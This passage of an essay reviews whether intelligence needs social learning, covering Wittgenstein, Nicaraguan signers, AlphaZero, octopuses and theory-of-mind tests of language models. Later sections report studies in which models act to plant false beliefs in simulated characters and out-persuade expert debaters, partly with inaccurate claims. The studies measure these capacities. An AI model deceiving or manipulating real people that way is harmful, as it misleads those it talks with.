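Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, published in 1953, supports a more radical claim. Suppose a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two, and does so correctly up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. The examples he had seen don't settle which continuation is correct, because they fit his rule as well as the teacher's. His feeling of having understood doesn't settle it either, because he has that feeling even as he writes 1,004. If whatever seems right to him is right, then there is no difference between following the rule and thinking that he follows it.

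Wittgenstein's answer appeals to a practice, an established way of using the rule. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that such a practice requires a community whose members can agree or disagree with the pupil. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that a practice requires regular use and the ability to correct mistakes, and that a solitary person could have both. For example, a castaway who cuts a notch for each day could notice that he had missed one yesterday.

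If the small network that learned addition modulo 113 gets a sum wrong, its answer may be wrong only because mathematicians have a practice of adding in a certain way. But the network's weights would produce the same answer if all mathematicians disappeared. Kripke's argument is about what makes an answer correct, and it doesn't imply that the learner needs to know anything about the people whose practice sets the standard.

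Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, applies a similar idea to skills. A cyclist can learn to balance alone in an empty yard. Riding in traffic also requires knowing when drivers give way and what their glances mean, and these customs differ between cities and change over time. Collins thinks language is like riding in traffic. The community keeps changing it, so a speaker must keep living among other speakers to stay fluent. A language model whose training text ends in March won't have learned a joke that people began making in April, although it may pick up the joke if someone supplies newer text.

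Collins's own research suggests that a person can learn a lot about a field through conversation alone. He spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their experiments or calculations. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were his. Unlike Collins, who learned by taking part in live conversations, a model gets most of its language from records of other people's.

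### Deaf signers in Nicaragua

Researchers can't raise children without language to see how their minds develop, but events in Nicaragua allow something close to a comparison. Deaf people there had no shared sign language until the late 1970s, when a new school brought many of them together. The first pupils developed a simple system of signs, and the children who came after them turned it into a full language. For years, many adults from the first group had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

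In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas compared eight signers from the first group with ten from the second. They asked the signers to describe short videos about people's mental states and counted the mental-state verbs in the descriptions. They also used a false-belief task, which requires very little language and tests whether someone can predict what a mistaken person will do. In one story that Scientific American describes, two boys put a toy under a bed, and one of them moves it while the other is out of the room. The signer sees the story in pictures and chooses between two endings, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place.

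In 2001, the first group used an average of 1.13 mental-state verbs and scored an average of 0.5 on the false-belief task, while the second group used 7.2 verbs and scored 3.8. By 2003, the first group's averages had risen to 3.9 verbs and a score of 1.5. The second group's verb use stayed about the same, at 7.4, but its score fell to 2.6, which makes it risky to compare scores directly across the two years. It is safer to compare the groups within each year. The first group's average false-belief score was 13% of the second's in 2001 and 58% in 2003.

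Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, considers this conclusive evidence that language has a causal role. The retest makes it unlikely that the older signers had missed an early period after which nobody can learn to pass. But the signers weren't randomly assigned to learn new verbs. They learned the verbs by spending time with younger signers, and those conversations may also have given them practice in following other people's thoughts. The sample was also small, with only eighteen people.

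Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language. These adults, known as homesigners, had invented gestures to use with their hearing families. Their jobs, friends and relatives had given them decades of social experience. They could correctly indicate what someone on the other side of a picture saw.

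In the false-belief tasks, each participant first made a mistake himself. He chose a plate of four cookies over plates of one and two, but all four were ceramic. In another trial, he tried to light a candle or a cigarette using a matchbox that turned out to contain a key. A newcomer then arrived, and the participant earned money by predicting what the newcomer would choose. None of the four homesigners predicted that the newcomer would make the same mistake. They expected him to take the plate with two real cookies and to match the box with a lock, so they had evidently remembered the facts and based their predictions on them instead of on the newcomer's belief.

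| Group | Passed the cookie task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-group Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Half of the Spanish speakers failed the task, although they had heard a full language since birth and several of them sold food for a living. It is hard to believe that those who failed did not know that a customer can be mistaken. The task probably also requires something that people practise at school or among strangers, and the homesigners lacked that too. Five of the first-group signers had taken a version of this task about ten years earlier and had not improved. Gagne and Coppola suggest that their language still had too few mental-state verbs.

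Studies of deaf people also support a role for language. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) bases the claim in its title on a study of 35 deaf young people in Peru. Deaf children who learn language late are also late to pass false-belief tasks that use almost no words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* takes this to suggest that children need language to develop the reasoning, not only to follow the instructions. But in one study reviewed in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, deaf participants' sign language ability did not predict their results on harder tasks, although the written format of the tests may have distorted those results.

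Another possibility is that everyone has some idea of belief from early on, and experience makes it easier to use. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* defends this view. It cites a task that asked no direct questions, which hearing infants passed at 23 months but deaf infants of hearing parents failed. Such an early difference could reflect how much conversation the infants had taken part in, as this view predicts. Tager-Flusberg expected that the Nicaraguan adults, too, might look towards the right place before they could choose the right picture, but nobody had tested this when she wrote.

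The homesigners are also evidence against the broader claim that intelligence requires a shared language. They failed at one particular kind of reasoning about beliefs, but they held jobs, remembered the tricks in the experiment, and had invented gesture systems with some of the grammatical structure of full languages.

### Thinking after language is lost

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess, and work out what another person falsely believes. Brain scans of healthy people also support the argument, because the regions that respond strongly when someone reads a sentence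 respond little or not at all when the same person does sums or solves a logic puzzle.

The patients with aphasia learned language as children and lost it as adults, so their results can be consistent with the work in Nicaragua. A person may need language to learn how to reason about beliefs, but not to continue doing so. Aphasia provides strong evidence against the view that people think in the words of their language, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have learned to think as they do without ever having had one. Infants and animals are better evidence on that question, and both solve many problems without words. Fedorenko and her colleagues also accept that language lets people pass on what they know, and Turing's claim depends mostly on that.

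### AlphaZero and the octopus

A single able learner without teachers would refute the claim that learning from others is logically necessary for every kind of intelligent performance. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, is a good candidate. Unlike its predecessor AlphaGo, which started from records of human games, AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, made random moves at first, and improved by playing against itself. After about four hours on several thousand specialized processors, it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

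AlphaZero never had to work out what someone else wanted or mistakenly believed. Self-play gave it an opponent, which one could count as social contact, but the opponent was a copy of itself and both sides could see the whole board. The program therefore shows that a learner can exceed every human expert in a demanding activity without human examples or social understanding.

Learning without other people may not be possible for every activity. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch, by having it play itself, at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. The program became stronger than human players in a two-player version. In the full game, it learned ways of playing that did not fit those of programs trained on human games. Playing the full game well depends on what the other players expect, and a program can't discover their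 customs by playing copies of itself. So the claim that some abilities require learning from others still stands, at least for abilities that consist of getting along with those same people.

AlphaZero does not refute the community claim either. People invented the rules of chess, including what counts as winning, and gave them to the program. A follower of Kripke could say that its outputs are chess moves only because people play chess. This may be true, but the program did not need to understand those people to beat them.

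Most octopus species live largely alone, and the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so no parent can teach the young. Yet octopuses in aquariums learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. In 2009, Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses off Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves along the sea floor and later assembled them as a shelter. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog has in its cerebral cortex. Because octopuses are mostly solitary, rivalry within large groups is unlikely to explain a nervous system of that size. Hunting, hiding, and controlling eight soft arms are more likely explanations.

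Octopuses make it very hard to maintain that all flexible problem-solving comes from teachers or evolved for social life, even though they inherit a great deal from evolution and are not perfectly solitary. Some live close together, and Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported in 1992 that octopuses could learn which of two balls to attack by watching another octopus.

Octopuses also fit Wang's view well. Most live only a year or two, and what an octopus learns about jars is lost when it dies, so its young cannot build on it.

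### The argument that machines can't join in

If human-level intelligence requires taking part in language and social life, a machine that can't do so will never have it. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no machine will ever have such intelligence. They present the AI researcher François Chollet as partly agreeing with them. By their account, he holds that human intelligence depends on innate dispositions, interaction with the environment and socialization, and that only a human being who is part of a society can have it.

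Their main argument has three premises:

1. The only way to build a machine with intelligence at least comparable to a person's is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

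Landgrebe and Smith conclude that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and that faster computers would not help. They regard languages and societies as even harder cases, because these are complex systems made up of complex systems. A neural network learns from a sample, and they believe that no sample of human dialogue can be representative, because context and implicit meaning vary so much. They accept that AlphaGo's success was stunning, but they attribute it to a closed setting with fixed rules.

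The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise is the most doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess without emulating a chess master's brain, and an aeroplane flies without emulating a bird. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is closed while conversation is open. But language models don't emulate a brain either. Training adjusts their weights until the output predicts text, and nobody needs a set of equations for the person who wrote it.

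The second premise depends on how good a prediction has to be. Nobody can predict a friend's next sentence exactly, yet people still talk to each other. If a machine only has to respond well enough to keep the conversation going, it does not need a complete model, which is impossible anyway.

The book came out in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, and asked why people's dealings with AI, such as their bank's computers, were still so unsatisfactory. Ernie Lepore, a philosopher who endorsed the book, wrote that every dialogue is different and that the old patterns never work. Language models have since held enormous numbers of conversations on subjects nobody chose in advance. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a particular character, and judged the model to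 be the human 73% of the time.

Five minutes of chat is far from mastering social life, and Landgrebe and Smith require a machine to cope with the world about as adequately as people do. Their point about samples also still has some merit, because a model may fail in a situation that its training text hardly covers, as KataGo failed with rings. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but it is much weaker than a proof that a machine can never master conversation.

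### Language models and the culture they learn from

A language model learns from what billions of people have written, though it has no childhood among other people. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large models should not be thought of as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, printing, markets and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a model that gives good advice about a leaking tap is passing on what plumbers and householders have written, in a form that suits the question.

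This describes well where much of a model's knowledge comes from, and it supports the acquisition claim for these systems. A model with the same design and no human text would know nothing about taps. But something can be both a store of culture and an agent. If Turing was right, a plumber is largely a product of other people's techniques, and we still consider the plumber intelligent. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Some of what a model learns this way comes from trying out solutions, as with AlphaZero, although the model starts from human text and people usually choose the problems.

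Social life may also influence the form of a model's reasoning. Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues, again including Evans, propose that these steps work like a debate among several people. They compared the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 with that of ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models more often wrote a question and answered it, changed perspective, and reconciled conflicting views.

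A comparison of this kind can't show that the conversational style helps, because better models might just happen to write that way. Kim and colleagues therefore strengthened a pattern of activations associated with surprise in conversation, such as when someone says "Oh!", in a small reasoning model. Its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. They also trained a model with rewards for correct answers, and conversational behaviour increased although nothing rewarded it directly. Models first trained on written dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

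These experiments make it likely that something in the conversational form is useful, but they don't establish that the model contains several points of view. An "Oh!" usually comes just before a speaker reconsiders, so the intervention may have worked by making the model check its arithmetic, which one person can do alone. The models had also been trained on many human arguments before this training began, so they would be expected to use a familiar form. Vygotsky would have expected a learner raised on conversation to keep using it when thinking alone. Whether a learner that had never encountered conversation would invent it is a separate question. AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world without doing so.

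## Whether learning from human language produces an understanding of minds

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but a language model first learns from human writing, which is influenced by the writers' beliefs and aims. Some researchers think a model can't predict such text well without learning something about the minds behind it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a general form of this view, in which great skill with language requires a model of whatever produces it. The paper contrasts this with the view of the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns without understanding them.

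### The argument from prediction

The argument has three premises:

1. What people write depends on what they believe and want, and on what they think others believe and want.
2. A program that represents these beliefs and wants will predict text better than one that doesn't.
3. Training favours whatever predicts text better.

If all three are true, a language model with enough training will come to represent beliefs and wants.

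People's beliefs and aims clearly influence what they write, at least in letters, stories and arguments, so representing them can help a model predict text. Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, Ben moves them to a hook, and Anna comes back and goes straight to the drawer. The training error on the final "drawer" is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. A model that tracks Anna's belief might assign it 0.9, for an error of 0.15 bits. A model that tracks only where the keys are might assign it 0.3, for an error of 1.74 bits. If one word in ten thousand depends on a false belief like this, tracking beliefs saves about 160 million bits over a trillion words. On the compression account of Marty and colleagues, this saving could justify a long and complicated rule.

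But the model could get most of this reduction in error from a shortcut that doesn't involve beliefs, such as "if someone leaves before an object moves, they will go to its first location". If the shortcut gives "drawer" a probability of 0.88, the error is 0.18 bits, and replacing it with a real account of belief reduces the error by only another 0.03 bits per case. The pressure to learn about beliefs is then about a fiftieth of what it first seemed. So representing minds has to predict text better than every simpler substitute, and whether it does depends on how often the substitutes fail in the text people write.

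Training also doesn't always find the best available predictor. For example, Ye and colleagues' transformer learned to count lines instead of following paths. Minds may also be harder to learn from text than grammar. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a sentence shows its own syntax but gives only indirect evidence of its writer's beliefs. At best, then, the argument makes social understanding likely in systems trained on enough human text. It doesn't apply to learning machines in general.

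### Maxi's chocolate

The moved-toy story that the Nicaraguan signers saw follows the pattern of an older false-belief test. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves for the playground. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of children aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine.

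The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If he had seen his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it is, without thinking about Maxi.

A famous story is a poor test for a language model because the model's training text probably includes the story and its answer. A small change to the story can make a memorised answer wrong. If Maxi watches through the window while his mother moves the chocolate, nearly all the words stay the same, but he will now look in the green cupboard.

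The early dispute about language models centered on changes of this kind. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In one such task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed the label. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony.

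Newer models make fewer mistakes on the standard task. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after someone had secretly moved an object from a blue one to a red one. People who know the true location tend to give it too much weight. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition, while GPT-4o's average ranged from 43% to about 77%. GPT-5's answers could come from understanding the character's ignorance or from following the rule about the first location.

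### Apples and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4o for this difference in two settings with the same logic. In the first, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one of them. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open.

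Jason can have three beliefs about each container and three combinations of tastes, which makes 27 cases. Walking to the basket makes sense in only four of them, when he believes that the box holds only the fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. In the other 23 cases (85%), he should open the box. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a calculation that combined Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the effort of walking than with simpler calculations that left something out, so it had done more than learn to answer "box".

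In the second setting, Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in five minutes and another in ninety. Each lasts two hours. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking, so every case has an exact counterpart in the first setting. If GPT-4o applied the same principles in both settings, its predictions should have matched almost perfectly, but the correlation was only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also showed the model what Jason did and asked what he must believe or like. The beliefs it inferred in the two settings correlated at 0.78, but the tastes at only 0.18.

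In a further test, GPT-4o's explanations did not reliably fit its own predictions, even within a single setting. If the model infers that Jason dislikes apples because he walked to the basket, then, given that he dislikes apples, it should predict that he will walk to the basket.

The two settings may be less alike than their logic suggests. Waiting 85 minutes is a much greater nuisance than walking fifty steps, so a sensible person might treat them differently. This could account for some of the mismatch between the settings, but not for the conflict between explanations and predictions within each one. A larger limitation is that Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other models to have the same problem, but their results can't show that GPT-5 or its successors do.

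### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a shallow cue that influences many models. They used twelve stories in which someone moves an object, each in sixteen versions, and in half of these the main character sees the move. Some versions ended with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and others with "John goes to get the book from the". The remaining versions changed the order in which the story mentioned the two places, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the last one. The researchers counted the place to which a model gave the higher probability as its answer.

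Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models with publicly available weights. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2. Its makers also published its training data, so the researchers could check that the data did not contain these stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of OLMo 2 after its initial training on text.

| Model size and wording | Character did not see the move | Character saw the move |
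|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, "goes to get" | 54% | 90% |
| 13 billion weights, "thinks" | 94% | 19% |
| 32 billion weights, "goes to get" | 83% | 75% |
| 32 billion weights, "thinks" | 98% | 35% |

With the word "thinks", the smaller model got only 19% right when John had watched the move, while guessing would give 50%. It usually answered that he had the wrong place in mind. A plausible reason is that people who know the book is on the shelf tend to say that John "knows" it is there, and say "thinks" when he may be mistaken. A model that learned this habit would do very well on false-belief tests without using the information about what John saw. The habit can't be the whole explanation, though, since the larger model got 83% right on false beliefs without the word "thinks".

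To test whether the word "thinks" causes the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the difference between a smaller OLMo 2 model's activations for matching "thinks" and "goes to get" questions. They then added this difference, which they call a think vector, to the model's activations as it processed a "goes to get" question from a story left out of the calculation. Accuracy rose when the character's belief was false and fell when it was true. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect.

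Larger models did better on tasks about false beliefs but worse on tasks about true ones, so testing only false beliefs would have shown steady progress. Training on instructions reduced the influence of the wording, while training for reasoning increased it. But the method did not let the reasoning models write out their steps, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the wording may interfere with real reasoning about beliefs, and they do not conclude that the models lack theory of mind. People show a weaker version of the same effect.

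OLMo 2 also learned grammar very early in training but needed many times more text before it did better than chance on false-belief tests. One would expect this if text gives only indirect evidence about minds.

### Looking for social machinery

If predicting text produces a general model of other minds, it should help a language model with pragmatics as well as with stories that test reasoning about beliefs. Pragmatics is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when a guest says "it's cold in here" and wants someone to close the window. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 open models on both kinds of task and found a correlation of 0.68 between the scores. Better models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that both abilities rely on the same mechanism.

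They therefore searched 20 of the models for units that responded more strongly to questions about mental states than to similar questions about other things. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a computer glitch changes her offer to one euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The model is asked either what Ben believes about Nora or how much money he ends up with. Both questions follow the same story, so a difference in activation probably comes from the question about belief. The researchers then set the most responsive units, at most 1% of the total, to zero.

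Switching off these units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the same number of unresponsive units did. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall. These results fit the idea of a shared social mechanism, but two other findings make it less certain. The drop in pragmatics scores was not shown statistically to be larger than the drop in general language scores. Switching off the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are and what happens to them. The shared mechanism may therefore be a general way of keeping track of a story, which any reader of a false-belief task would need.

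Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered individual weights instead of switching off units. They identified the weights that most influenced false-belief tasks, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the rest of that set with an average value. Changing a few weights per hundred thousand lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on theory-of-mind tasks from 62% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67% to 43%. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

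Changing these few weights also harmed general language ability, so the result doesn't show that they contain the model's understanding of minds. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point, rose from 6.1 to 7.5 in Llama-3-8B. Most of the models became worse at copying text, especially long passages, and scored lower on a broad test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace this damage to the mechanism that tracks word positions. A model that loses track of word order will have trouble with a story that depends on whether Maxi left before his mother moved the chocolate. Jamba, which handles word positions differently, did slightly better after the same treatment.

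The averages also combine opposite changes. After the damage, the version of Llama-3-8B trained on instructions got 96% of the bag stories right when Sam's belief was false, up from 88%. But when she opened the bag and saw the contents, its score fell from 41% to 17%. So the damaged model could still give the false-belief answer, and gave it more often even in stories where that answer was wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried several amounts of damage for each model and reported the one with the largest effect on theory of mind, which makes the effect look stronger than a single planned test would.

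### Putting a belief into someone's head

Answering a question about Maxi is different from arranging for Maxi to be mistaken. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave language models control over a small simulated world and told them what its characters should end up believing. The models could send characters in and out of rooms and move or change objects, but could not talk to anyone.

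For example, the goal might be for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model has to send Liam to the kitchen while the machine is there, take him out, and then move the machine to the lobby. If it moves the machine first, Liam will see that it isn't in the kitchen. Harder goals combined several beliefs or involved beliefs about beliefs, such as Ava wrongly believing that Liam thinks the machine is in the lobby.

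Slater and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models on 600 tasks, which forty people also attempted. For each task, the researchers wrote a matching story with questions about the same beliefs. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
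| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Sonnet, Opus and Gemini answered questions about false beliefs slightly better than GPT-5 but were much worse at producing false beliefs. The acting tasks also require planning, and every part of the goal has to be true at the end, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that these models understood less about beliefs. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the people, who first had to pass two simple practice tasks.

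GPT-5's mistakes in answering questions about beliefs hardly predicted its mistakes in acting to produce them. It failed to produce the beliefs in 27% of the tasks where it had got the matching questions wrong, compared with 20% of all the tasks. One would still expect a model with a single account of belief to have trouble with the same beliefs in both formats. Slater and colleagues also changed the scene, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception, while keeping the logic of the task the same. Every model with a substantial success rate varied more across scenes than people did. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words than people do, and they do not rule out shortcuts.

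However, the shortcut in this case may be close to a real understanding of minds. Characters in the simulated world form beliefs by seeing events, so a model could solve the tasks by keeping a list of what each character last saw. This list is a simple causal model of belief because it connects what someone has seen to what they think. It leaves out wants, suspicion, forgetting and lies, but it always correctly predicts where the characters in this world go.

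GPT-5 was the most capable model in this experiment, and models released since then might do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included some later models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it measured persuasion and did not directly test reasoning about beliefs.

### Whether persuasion shows understanding

The swindler in the hospital could sell his guarantee because he understood what the patient feared. If language models are better than people at changing minds, they might also understand minds better.

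Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for the same political positions in typed conversations. The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win bonuses, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. Of these debaters, 43 returned after practicing for about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The AI beat them by 4.1 points.

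In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

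The AI's advantage over the debaters therefore seems to come from the amount of information it delivers, which requires no special insight into the listener. A leaflet can also change a reader's mind without understanding the reader. The slowed AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which required following the conversation and answering objections. That takes some skill at responding to people, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the skill depends on representing their beliefs.

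In the final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But Hackenburg and colleagues had told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so it did not have to work out for itself what would move a donor.

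Participants' ratings of how well their partner understood them are also poor evidence of understanding. In the debating experiments, these ratings fell by about 7 points when the AI had to write shorter, slower messages, though the model was otherwise the same and presumably understood people just as well. A better test would give the model false information about a listener's concerns and measure how much less persuasive it became. The drop should be large if the model persuades by understanding the listener, and small if it persuades by making many claims.

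### How to tell a theory from a stock of heuristics

Muchovej and colleagues list three properties that a theory of mind should have. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, wants and costs systematically. It should be abstract, so that the same principles apply to fruit and to films. And it should be consistent, so that the principles that explain an action would also have predicted it. A machine could meet these requirements with a theory quite unlike a human one. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, also requires a machine to explain behaviour as well as predict it. He expects a theory of mind to be most useful in rare situations, where there are few past examples.

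Suppose Maxi's mother phones him at the playground and tells him that the chocolate is now in the green cupboard. He will look there, he won't be surprised to find it, and he can tell his sister where it is. If his mother instead lies and says that it is in the fridge, all of these predictions change, although the chocolate hasn't moved. A model that represents Maxi's belief as one thing with many effects can get every prediction right by updating that belief. A model that relies on a stock of heuristics needs a suitable rule for each prediction, and will probably lack one for the less common ones.

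People don't meet this standard perfectly either. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that people may also replace reasoning about minds with easier heuristics when these are good enough. A fair comparison would therefore give people the same altered stories and look at where they make mistakes as well as how many they make.

Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because a large enough collection of rules could pass any finite list of tests. Researchers would also have to find the activations that represent Maxi's belief and replace them with activations from a story in which he believes something else. If the model has a causal account of his mind, its answers about where he will look, what he will say and whether he will be surprised should all change together. Its answers about his mother's belief and the real location of the chocolate should stay the same. The think vector of Kouwenhoven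 and colleagues is a step in this direction, since it changed a model's answers by intervening inside the model. But it changed a general tendency to treat people as mistaken, regardless of what they had seen.

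## Whether understanding others brings concern for them

A language model that can deceive Liam about the coffee machine has a skill that swindlers also need, but it may not care if the mistake hurts him. Some writers still expect understanding to bring concern, because a learner that models someone else's pain may have to use the same machinery that registers its own. Researchers can check this in people, because injuries and disorders can damage one capacity and spare another.

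### How the kinds of empathy come apart in people

The neuroscientist Simone Shamay-Tsoory proposed that people use one system to infer what others believe and intend, and another to infer what they feel. Part of her evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing*, these patients have trouble recognising the feeling behind an ironic comment, which suggests that the area is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy. However, a listener can recognise that a comment is bitter without feeling bitter, so this task seems to measure cognitive empathy. It separates knowing what people feel from knowing what they believe.

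Other reviews draw the boundaries differently. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* links damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain with a loss of affective empathy, and damage to the medial prefrontal cortex with a loss of cognitive empathy. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports that training and brain stimulation change cognitive empathy more reliably than affective empathy. The exact regions remain uncertain, but damage and treatment would probably not affect the two kinds of empathy so differently if they were a single capacity.

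Concern can also fail on its own. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game where they divided money. Most people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

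Patients with ventromedial brain damage might be unable to empathise, or they might prefer not to. Scheffer and colleagues tested whether they prefer not to, comparing 13 of these patients with 13 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a picture of a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they had to focus on the child's feelings, and if they chose the other, they had to describe the child's appearance. The patients with ventromedial damage chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy group. In a second version, the three groups chose to imagine another person's reaction to a picture 33%, 33% and 31% of the time, respectively.

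Scheffer and colleagues predicted that the patients would avoid empathy, but found no sign that they did. The groups were small, and choosing a card in a laboratory is much easier than sitting with an upset relative. Still, these patients seem willing to attend to other people's feelings, although earlier studies found that patients with similar damage read feelings poorly and don't respond to them generously.

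Psychopaths are the most familiar example of people who understand others without concern for them. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime* describes psychopathy as a problem with affective empathy that leaves cognitive empathy intact, and autism as the reverse. This contrast may be too simple. Scheffer and colleagues cite studies in which psychopathic offenders did not empathise spontaneously but did when the experimenters encouraged them, so the offenders may be able to empathise but not do it. Others doubt that psychopaths differ from ordinary people only in lacking empathy, because psychopaths often have blunted emotions in general and learn poorly from punishment.

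These accounts disagree about what is missing, but under all of them a person can work out what a victim feels and harm the victim anyway. So understanding does not guarantee concern. A learner without such a disorder might still normally acquire both.

### The case for empathy by default

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defends this possibility in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He considers a learner with a world model, which predicts what will happen, and a reward model, which predicts how good or bad each situation will be for the learner. No learner can experience every situation, so the reward model has to generalise from familiar situations to new ones that the world model represents similarly.

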